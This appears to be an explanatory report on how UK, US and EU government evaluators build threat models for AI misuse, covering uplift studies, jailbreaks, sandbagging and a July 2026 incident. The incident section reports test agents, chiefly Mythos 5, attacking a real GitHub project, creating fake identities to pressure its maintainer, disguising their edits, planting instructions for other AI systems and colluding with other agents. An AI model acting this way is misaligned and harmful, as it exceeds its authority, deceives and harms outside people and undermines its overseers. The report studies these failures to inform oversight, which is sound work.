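# Who audits the threat models of government AI evaluators, and how their blind spots could be checked

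## What is a threat model, and how does it shape a government AI evaluation?

Several governments now test whether advanced AI models could help people do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. The main government evaluators are the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, and the AI Office in the European Union. They use smaller, safer tests because they can't test for the harm itself, for example by giving someone a model and a laboratory and waiting to see whether an epidemic follows. They then rely on a chain of reasoning to judge from the results whether a model could help someone cause that harm.

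That reasoning starts from a threat model, which states who could cause a harm, with what resources and by what steps, and what stands in the way. The practice comes from computer security, where engineers work out who might attack a system before they decide how to defend it.

### Who the evaluators are

AISI is the oldest of the three. The UK government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it its present name in February 2025. It tests whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, whether they can act on their own and evade human control, how strong developers' safeguards are, and how models affect society. By October 2025 it had studied more than 30 systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI cannot compel anyone to take part. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes it as "not a regulator"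 and a "secondary check". It gives feedback to developers and informs policymakers, but developers decide what to release.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It focuses on national security, and it too works by agreement with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other agencies may join the testing. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also reports that the center has been renamed the Center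 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its record dates from its time as CAISI.

President Trump opened a second American track in June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, which sets up a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a participating developer's model meets the classified threshold, the government asks for up to 30 days' access before the first outside partners get it. This is also voluntary. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, though a bill introduced in Congress in November 2026 would require developers to submit to National Security Agency reviews.

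The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives it legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, to check that a developer is complying with the Act or to investigate what the Act calls systemic risks. The Act's code of practice names four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Commission can demand access to a model and appoint outside experts to test it. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

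Government evaluators bring independence and knowledge of attackers to the testing of AI models. Developers also test their own models and know them better, but they have a financial stake in the results. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide meant mainly for developers, describes a division of labour in which companies understand what a model can do, while government bodies hold sensitive information about threat actors, past incidents and emerging scenarios. For chemical and biological risks, the draft describes government supplying the threat profiles against which companies then test. CAISI's agreements also allow for testing in classified settings. The access to secrets that makes a government evaluator valuable is also a reason why outsiders may be unable to read part of its threat model.

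### The parts of a threat model

Take one case and keep it: a novice who wants to make a biological weapon and turns to an AI model for help.

The novice is the actor. The NIST draft separates states from non-state actors, and divides the latter into organised violent groups, individuals with advanced scientific training, and lone actors or small groups with malicious intent but little expertise, which is where the novice belongs. The next element is the actor's resources, meaning skill, time, money and the ability to obtain materials. Access to the model needs its own entry because it matters so much. The novice might use an ordinary chat product with its safeguards working, defeat those safeguards with a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests to get around them), or use a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download.

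A threat model also covers the steps to harm, from the first idea to the release of an agent, and the barriers along the way. NIST sorts these barriers into technical, operational and motivational ones. Technical barriers include the need for hands-on knowledge that laboratory workers pick up by practice. Operational barriers include the need for equipment and suppliers' screening of customers. Motivational barriers include the fear of getting caught and the belief that the project is too difficult. Finally, a threat model considers the scale of harm, placing agents that spread from person to person in a different class from those that do not.

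Changing any of these produces a different threat model, with different implications for the same AI system. A state laboratory may already have a good chance of success by known methods, so a chatbot adds little. It could add more for the novice, who starts with a lower chance. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), confines its analysis to individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and says that anthrax and state programmes need separate treatment.

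Evaluators want to measure uplift, which is how much the AI model increases the novice's chance of completing the harmful task compared with other available tools. In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute gave internet search as an example of an existing tool. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* defines uplift as help beyond what the person already knows, which is a lower bar because a search engine would also meet it. Two evaluators could study the same model and the same kind of novice but report quite different amounts of uplift because only one of them let the control group go online.

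### From the threat model to a judgement

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name, describes how staff turn a threat model into a test. They map pathways to harm, which they call risk modelling, and then design evaluations around those pathways. Since they cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, they look for a safe proxy task that requires the same abilities.

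For the novice, one such task is writing a laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AISI researchers studied people without a scientific background who used frontier models to write protocols for a virology procedure, and compared them with a group who had only the internet. The comparison measures whether models help people write protocols, but it rests on the assumptions that a lack of written instructions is among the things that stop a novice, and that a person who can produce good instructions is meaningfully closer to carrying them out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a large gap between designing a biological threat with an AI system and executing the design in a laboratory, especially for people without training.

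Some tests measure even less directly how much a model would help a novice. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, measures a model's accuracy on each question. FedScoop quotes a Scale researcher who hopes it will show how much uplift a novice could get. Inferring uplift from accuracy requires assuming that novices would ask questions like these and could act on the answers. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, draws the same distinction in its *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*: benchmarks usually measure whether a model can perform a task, whereas a test for dangerous capabilities should measure how that performance changes a credible path to harm.

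Once the evaluator has a task, it has to get the model to do its best at it through the choice of prompts, tools, computing budget and settings. This is called elicitation, and it makes a large difference. In one experiment at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around a leading model and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points, without changing the model. In *Early lessons*, AISI conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get nearly as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor could.

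For a novice, though, the ceiling may be the wrong target, because novices do not spend two weeks on engineering. AISI's staff propose prompts that imitate an inexperienced user, perhaps copied from recorded conversations with real ones. Testing with expert prompts assumes that expert methods will reach novices, for example because someone posts a working jailbreak online, while testing with clumsy prompts assumes they won't. Either test would be unreliable if the model sandbagged, meaning that it deliberately underperformed. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could sandbag when told to, but had not caught one doing it unprompted.

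AISI then scores the protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. AI graders apply the scale, and staff have checked selected protocols in a real laboratory. In the comparison with internet users, people with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The same odds ratio can imply different success rates, depending on the baseline. Odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 34% of the AI group succeeded if 10% of the internet group had, but only about 4.5% if 1% had. Interpreting the score also means assuming that volunteers can stand in for someone with a grievance and perhaps months to spare, and the result can depend on how much time the volunteers get and whether they are rewarded for trying hard.

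The last link is the judgement, in which officials tell a developer or a minister whether the result is a cause for concern. AISI aims to define capability thresholds, levels of ability that should trigger some action, and to settle in advance which results would count as crossing one. Its staff presented this as a longer-term ambition. They wrote that without detailed risk modelling, "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks". The judgement depends on how many people would attempt such an attack, whether a supplier's screening would stop them, and how many people a successful attack would kill, none of which the protocol test measures.

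### Three things to audit

"Audit" can mean at least three jobs here, and it is easy to do one of them and believe one has done another.

An auditor can examine the AI model, as AISI and CAISI do when they check a developer's claims about its system.

An auditor can check whether an evaluator's AI graders agree with human experts, whether the model saw the test questions in training, and whether staff kept the tasks they used for elicitation separate from the tasks they used for scoring. AISI has procedures for much of this. Its staff write up methods and draft reports before they receive a model, and research directors and external advisers review both.

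An auditor can instead examine the assumptions behind the test, such as whether a novice is the right person to worry about, whether writing the protocol is the step where novices fail, and whether the barriers the threat model relies on still exist. In a threat-model audit, people who did not make the assumptions and do not answer to those who did examine them this way. They look for blind spots, which are false or missing assumptions that the evaluator's own tests would not reveal.

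The clause about the evaluator's own tests is the important one, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a novice has to write a usable plan and then do everything else, and AI raises the chance of writing the plan from 10% to 34%. If one in ten novices with a plan would go on to succeed, AI raises the overall chance of success from 1% to 3.4%, which is alarming. If only one in 10,000 would, the overall chance rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3.4 in 100,000. But if the model also helps enough with laboratory work to raise that later success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the overall chance becomes about 0.34%, more than 300 times what it was without AI.

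The protocol test gives the same result in all three cases, 10% against 34%. The cases differ only in the stage that the test left out. Even an evaluator who runs the test flawlessly will overstate the danger or miss it if they are wrong about that stage.

Repeating a test makes its score more precise but doesn't close the gap between what the test measures and what the evaluator wants to know. AISI's researchers typically repeat each task ten times per model because a single run is noisy. The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, so a thousand runs would give an estimate ten times as precise as ten. But if the evaluator reads the score as a measure of overall risk, the expected squared error is the variance of a single run divided by the number of runs, plus the square of the bias, which is that gap. Extra runs shrink the first term and leave the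 second unchanged. If anything, they make matters worse, because a narrow confidence interval can make the score seem a more reliable measure of overall risk than it is.

A different test can sometimes reveal a mistaken assumption that repeating the same test would miss. AISI's staff found that models' performance varied greatly between areas of cyber work, and concluded that a low score in one area is not enough to judge how much a model could help in others. AISI was able to correct this assumption itself only because somebody had decided to test the other areas.

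The order in which AISI runs its tests makes that decision less likely in some cases than in others. Under the pilot scheme in *Early lessons*, automated tests come first, and worrying or surprising results trigger expert probing and perhaps a study with human participants, which can take several weeks. This is sensible when time before a release is short, and it guards well against the false alarms that the NIST draft warns of, where a benchmark suggests a danger that more realistic testing does not confirm. It guards less well against missed dangers. If the automated tests do not cover the route an attacker would take, they will not trigger the later tests, and AISI lists false negatives in the lower tiers as an open question. Escalation also does not help when the threat model causes the false alarm. A human study of protocol-writing, however careful, tests the same kind of novice on the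 same step. If that step was never what held novices back, the study will confirm the uplift without revealing the error in the threat model.

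## Which assumptions about attackers and harm could be wrong?

Four assumptions in a threat model are especially open to doubt: who the attacker is, what holds the attacker back, what the attacker would use without an AI model, and how much added risk is too much. There is now a good deal of evidence about the obstacles attackers face in biology, but almost none about how much added risk to accept.

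### Who the attacker is

Far more people lack laboratory training than have it, so a model that made up for the training would greatly enlarge the pool of possible attackers. That is a good reason to worry about novices, but whether a safeguard is adequate also depends on which attacker the evaluator assumes. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute have found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they have tested. In tests of biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to get through one model's safeguards and more than seven hours to get through the other's. The institute expects a novice to need far longer. The stronger safeguards may well stop a lone amateur, but getting through them is about a day's work for a skilled group.

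For cyberattacks, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) covers both sophisticated and less skilled attackers. Teams of cyber and AI specialists probe models by hand, because automated tests often miss what a sophisticated attacker could get out of a model. AISI also planned studies that compare less skilled people using AI with similar people who have only the internet. It left its biology and chemistry work out of the agenda, so outsiders can't tell whether that work also covers both kinds of attacker.

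The most exact description of an attacker in any of the official documents concerns theft. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code of practice on severe risks, developers agree to protect their models' weights against outside groups equivalent to about ten experienced professionals. Such a group has several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no foothold in the target organisation. Anyone who thinks this assumption is too weak can propose another number. For misuse, the code asks developers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, but leaves developers to write the scenarios that define those attackers.

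An AI system may also cause harm without a malicious user, and a threat model that starts with a person who wants to do harm would not cover this. The Autonomous Systems team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies this possibility with methods from the nuclear and aviation industries, such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In its 2025 trends report, AISI said that two models had succeeded on more than 60% of a set of simplified self-replication tasks, though it had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted. In the July 2026 incident, agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI also reported on its *Blog* that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carries out unsanctioned attacks in simulation more often than its predecessors.

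### What holds the attacker back

AISI's biology and chemistry results mostly concern knowledge. The institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one for each subject, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts in biology, or roughly 61%. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%. In mid-2025 models also began to score higher than experts on questions that included photographs, such as one a beginner might take of a contaminated dish.

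The UK AI Security Institute also found that models struggled to design a whole plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. The models could search databases for the DNA sequences they needed, but they sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order.

All of this happens on a screen, as did the comparison in which people with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. It also said that AISI had tested the capability in a real laboratory, when AISI had only checked selected protocols there.

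AISI reports that in its internal laboratory studies, novices could succeed at hard practical tasks when they had a model to help them, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. But it doesn't give success rates or say how many people managed the same tasks without AI. The people who consulted the model more may have succeeded because they were more persistent.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised controlled trial in a real laboratory, which earlier evidence had lacked. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them had the internet, and one group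 also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) turned off.

Participants had five tasks that together imitate reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was to learn to measure small volumes of liquid. The next three formed the core sequence and were to keep human cells alive, assemble plasmids and produce a virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. The last was to measure RNA. Participants received no protocols and had to work out which reagents they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

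Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. Even there the evidence was borderline (P = 0.059), though it was stronger among people who attended nearly every session. People with AI also succeeded in cell culture about six days sooner.

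Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had committed to in advance. For the core sequence, the same model estimated that AI would multiply the chance of success by only 1.32, again with a wide interval, so the 1.4 should not be compounded across three steps to conclude that AI nearly triples the chance of completing them all.

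If the advantage AISI found in writing protocols had carried over in full to doing the work, the AI group's odds of success would have been 4.7 times the internet group's. Since 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, that would mean about 25% of the AI group, or 19 people, but only four succeeded. The upper end of the trial's confidence interval allows for only about 17%. AISI's own interval started at 2.8, which would imply about 16%, so the trial doesn't quite exclude AISI's lowest figure. The two studies also used different models and tasks. Still, much of the advantage in writing protocols seems to disappear when people do the lab work.

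The trial logs suggest some reasons. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but often supplied wrong sequences and reagents for assembling plasmids, errors that a beginner would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if part of the difficulty is knowing what healthy cells look like. AISI had reported that people who used models more were more successful, but Hong and colleagues found no clear link between use and success at cell culture.

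The trial's designers also misjudged which steps would be hard. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, while a separate panel of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The designers and the panel both overestimated how well participants would do at cloning and virus production. Yet more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which the designers had expected to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique from a mentor. A threat model that assumed cell culture would stop novices would have been wrong. These misjudgements matter as much as the headline result because government threat models rely on the same kind of expert judgement about which steps are hard.

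The trial left much untested. Participants were given a ready laboratory and materials, so it did not test whether they could get past a supplier's screening, and none of them wanted to hurt anyone. They did the tasks separately and never had to join them into one project. Eight weeks of four-hour sessions, with no homework allowed, is less than a determined person might put in. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the result as a worst case.

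The models used in the trial are also old. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report is almost as dated, since it covers models released no later than October 2025. A second randomised trial came out in the same month as this one, and *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the two trials the most rigorous attempts yet to ground the subject in empirical evidence. No public trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models in a physical laboratory.

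### What the comparison is

Firewalls blocked the trial's control group from using every known AI tool, including the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results. This is the right way to measure what AI adds in total, but it poorly represents what a novice would do if one company held back one model, because the novice would use another.

An attacker without access to a new closed model could often download an open one for free. The UK AI Security Institute put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months. Compared with the open model, a new closed model may add very little risk, and its developer could fairly say so. But if every developer compares its model with the last one, nobody measures the total increase in risk. If five releases each raise a novice's chances of success by 20%, each increase would look minor, but together they would multiply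 those chances by about two and a half.

The EU code includes such comparisons. A developer can skip independent outside testing for a model that is no more capable than an existing "safe reference model" and creates no materially different route to harm. It can also disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. The code's security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would have little reason to steal it. Skipping this work is sensible, provided that somebody assessed the reference model against the right threats.

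AISI compares models against several baselines. For crime, its researchers ask what a model adds to the internet and the dark web (sites that ordinary browsers and search engines don't reach), which is a higher bar than ordinary search. For scientific knowledge, they compare models with PhD-level experts. This comparison measures how good a model's advice is, but not how much of it a novice can use.

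### Where the line falls

Even if everyone accepted the estimate of 1.4, a government would still have to decide whether that increase was too much, which depends partly on how many people an attack would kill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a successful attack in a given year is one in 1,000 and AI multiplies it by 1.4. AI then adds 400 expected deaths a year if an attack would kill a million people, but only 0.004 if it would kill ten. Experiments on novices can't establish which death toll is right, or how many expected deaths a government should tolerate in exchange for the model's benefits.

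How a government responds to the trial also depends on the burden of proof it sets. A government that acts only on statistically significant uplift would do nothing, while one that acts unless it can rule out a doubling of the risk would act, because the trial's interval extends to 2.62. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence, so a government that requires statistical significance would usually miss an effect of that size.

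Under the EU's code, developers make the initial definition of risk tiers, based on what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must also explain why their criteria keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors such as poor elicitation. The European Commission sees this reasoning, but the code contains no common number to check it against.

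### What the official lists include

The three lists serve different purposes. AISI's list covers its own research. The American list, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the duties of the body that most documents still call CAISI. The EU list is for developers to use in deciding what to assess, so it only indirectly shows what the AI Office will look for.

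| Harm | AISI | CAISI | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Listed | Listed | Must assess |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Not named | Not named | Must assess |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | Must assess |
| Loss of control | Listed | Not named | Must assess |
| Manipulation of people | Listed | Only foreign influence through adversaries' models | Must assess |
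| Fraud and other crime | Listed | Not named | Illegal content is an example to consider |
| Backdoors in foreign models | Not named | Listed | Not among the four mandatory risks |
| Wider social and economic harm | Listed | Not named | Several examples to consider |

CAISI may work on risks that aren't on its public list. It leads a taskforce on national-security testing that includes the Departments of Defense and Energy, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, and the Energy Department looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Loss of control isn't on the list either, but CAISI has published research on models that cheat in tests.

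AISI says it chooses risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government body is well placed to tackle. When the British government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The EU code, however, includes discrimination among the examples developers should consider.

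CAISI says it focuses on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. As part of its work on international competition, it also checks foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour, and it has assessed Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Focusing on demonstrable risks protects companies from speculative demands, but an agency that waits for a demonstration may act too late. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes how the release of Anthropic's Mythos model caught the US government unprepared. Officials hurriedly set up a task force, and weeks later the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to the model. IFP wants the government to anticipate advances in biology, automated AI research and robotics. CAISI's examples don't include the last two.

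The EU's reasons come from the legal definition of systemic risk, which requires a harm to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread at scale. Four risks are mandatory. Developers must also consider others, ranging from public mental health to the concentration of power, but they decide which of these their model poses. Speed and irreversibility count towards treating a risk as systemic, so a slow harm can still qualify but is less likely to.

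### Do official threat models overstate misuse or miss it?

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, thinks officials have overreached. When he renamed the American institute in June 2025, he said that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. No test result could settle that charge, because it is about motives.

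*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, examines how much open models add to the risk from existing technology. It covers several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and concludes that existing research was too weak to determine this. On this view, showing that a model can explain something dangerous is very little evidence of added risk until somebody checks what a search engine, a textbook or an older model would have provided.

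If officials exaggerate a danger, developers of open models stand to lose more than developers of closed ones. A company that sells access to a closed model can respond to a warning by adding monitoring and blocking some requests. Once a model's weights are public, users can cheaply strip out its refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't patch their copies. A developer who takes the warning seriously may therefore have to remove the capability or not publish the model. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data might let developers publish a model without the dangerous capability. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well for open models of proteins, but that further training might undo it.

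The laboratory trial gives this side real support. Models that beat experts on benchmarks did not give novices the skills of virologists, so treating benchmark scores as a measure of danger would have been a mistake in the summer of 2025. But the trial doesn't show that the danger was negligible. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the uncertainty interval includes effects large enough to worry about. The features of open models that make a false alarm serious also make a missed danger serious, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

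The opposite complaint is that officials are watching the wrong people use the wrong tools. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that language models now help both experts and beginners to use specialised biological AI, such as programs that design proteins. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped to fund the trial by Hong and colleagues, makes a similar case in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). It warns that an AI agent could coordinate several such tools through a whole project, from planning to automated laboratory work. The agent would only have to reduce the expertise people need to run existing tools, not discover any new biology.

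RAND, a US research organisation, found few benchmarks that examine whether agents can choose and operate specialised biological tools. The biosecurity group SecureBio describes a partial exception in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*. The test compared how well AI agents and PhD biologists who could code did some of the computer work involved in assembling viral DNA. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures, but their results were mixed on tasks that called for biological creativity.

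A better design produced on a computer won't help novices if they fail at the bench. But a group with trained biologists already has the laboratory skills, and may lack exactly the computational skill that an agent supplies. Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded experienced people, so their trial provides no reassurance about such a group. AISI has started to look at part of the problem. In October 2026, it reported that it had tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting a tool to vetted users will do less to keep it from others who have a capable agent.

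Some harms build up slowly over millions of ordinary conversations, with no attacker and no single event. Bias is one example, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, criticised the decision to take it out of the remit of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. AISI reports that more than a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and no test in the weeks before a release could show what years of such use will do. AISI does run surveys and trials on such questions. It can also fairly argue that a small institute should concentrate on work only a government can do, such as tests that draw on secret intelligence, but that argument holds only if another body has the access and the duty to study what AISI leaves out.

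Officials could be overestimating how much a chatbot helps a novice and underestimating how much a set of agents helps a trained team. The evidence so far leans that way, but only weakly on the second point, because nobody has published a trial that tests it. Such a trial would give experienced biologists in a laboratory current agents and specialised tools, and compare them with equally experienced colleagues who have neither. It would be harder to run safely and harder to publish than a trial with beginners.

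## What did the AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident reveal about its assumptions?

In July 2026, while AISI was testing how well AI models could hack, some of the models began acting against real people and organisations on the internet without being told to. AISI had designed the test around a human attacker using a model as a tool, and several of its assumptions about the models, the task and its own monitoring turned out to be wrong.

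### What happened

The test compared two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where an AI agent has to meet a goal such as finding protected data. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran seven models on the ranges 122 times in total. They isolated the agents from the institute's other systems but gave them internet access, because a capable attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. They also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. AISI describes both choices as common practice, and Anthropic says it is standard to run cyber evaluations without those filters.

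In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations can use, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people will install. An agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add such code to a public project on GitHub. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems. One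 left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

This went on from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The maintainer refused the malicious code. AISI wrote in its technical report that "to the best of our knowledge, no real-world harm resulted", as quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the incident on 5 August.

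### The assumptions that failed

AISI's candid account of the causes lets a reader identify four assumptions that failed. The most important was that internet access was an acceptable risk. AISI writes that it had accepted this risk with earlier generations of models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

The earlier judgement may well have been right. An agent that loses track of its task after twenty minutes can't spend days deceiving a stranger, even with unrestricted network access. The models then improved while the rule stayed the same, and apparently nothing in AISI's procedures required anyone to review it. AISI doesn't say in the post when staff made the judgement, what evidence they had, or what finding would have changed their minds. It does say it already uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had the means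 to restrict access here.

Several warnings gave AISI reason to re-examine its assumptions. In April 2026, it reported on its blog that an agent inside one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. On 21 July, it reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. That month, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that autonomous agents had breached its systems, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its cyber tests. These warnings are easier to connect in hindsight, and two came in the same month as the incident.

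AISI also assumed it didn't need to tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. It gave them no specific instruction against exploiting the open internet or against social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developer intends, needed such an instruction. AISI had switched off the filters, one of the developers' protections, and was relying on alignment training to work without them.

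A later experiment suggests that an instruction not to attack would have made the attack much less likely but would not have reliably prevented it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI re-ran Mythos 5 in a simulation, starting just before it submitted the malicious code. A model can handle only so much text at once, so on long tasks software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the internet was real. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

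That is a fall from 100% to 12%, although with so few runs the true figure could be from about 3% to 31%. An operator would normally put such an instruction in the prompt rather than in a summary, so the result may not hold in ordinary use. Still, AISI had left out an easy precaution that would probably have prevented most of the attacks.

The third assumption was that agents could solve the task as AISI had set it. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the intended limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, but this can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same with the correct instructions.

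Mythos 5 also assumed that the exercise was well designed. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, one recurring argument was that the exercise must have a reliable solution, so its designers must control the only route the model had found. Another was that no genuine exercise would authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer couldn't be an outsider. Both arguments are circular because they rely on the attack being part of the exercise, but a faulty prompt could make them more tempting.

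Finally, AISI assumed that general security monitoring would be enough. It caught unusual traffic after the fact, but nothing monitored the agents' actions as they ran. The test's score would not have revealed the problem either if it recorded only whether an agent completed the challenge.

All four assumptions are easier to make if the attacker in the threat model is always a person. Internet access then looks like a way to make the test realistic, and nobody asks what the model might do with it on its own initiative. AISI had staff who studied autonomous AI, but this was a test of misuse. In its reflections on the incident, AISI accepts that harm may also come from capable agents that exceed their authority in an internal research setting, a description that also fits an evaluator's own laboratory.

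### Why Mythos 5 attacked

The agents may have believed that everyone they met was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 called its targets "personas" during the incident, and much of its environment was simulated.

The October study makes this innocent explanation hard to defend. When the researchers paused the task and asked Mythos 5 directly, they had to add about four pieces of information, on average, before it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, yet its rate of attack didn't fall. Its reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were also poor, and the invalid ones all favored that conclusion. It often took a file written for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers use such assistants. It gave invalid reasons more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain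 them.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning the model tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it finish its task. They hypothesize that training rewarded this habit, but they had no detailed information about the training. They also relied on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and had no clear way to verify either.

Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that, in Anthropic's separate analysis of the incident, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

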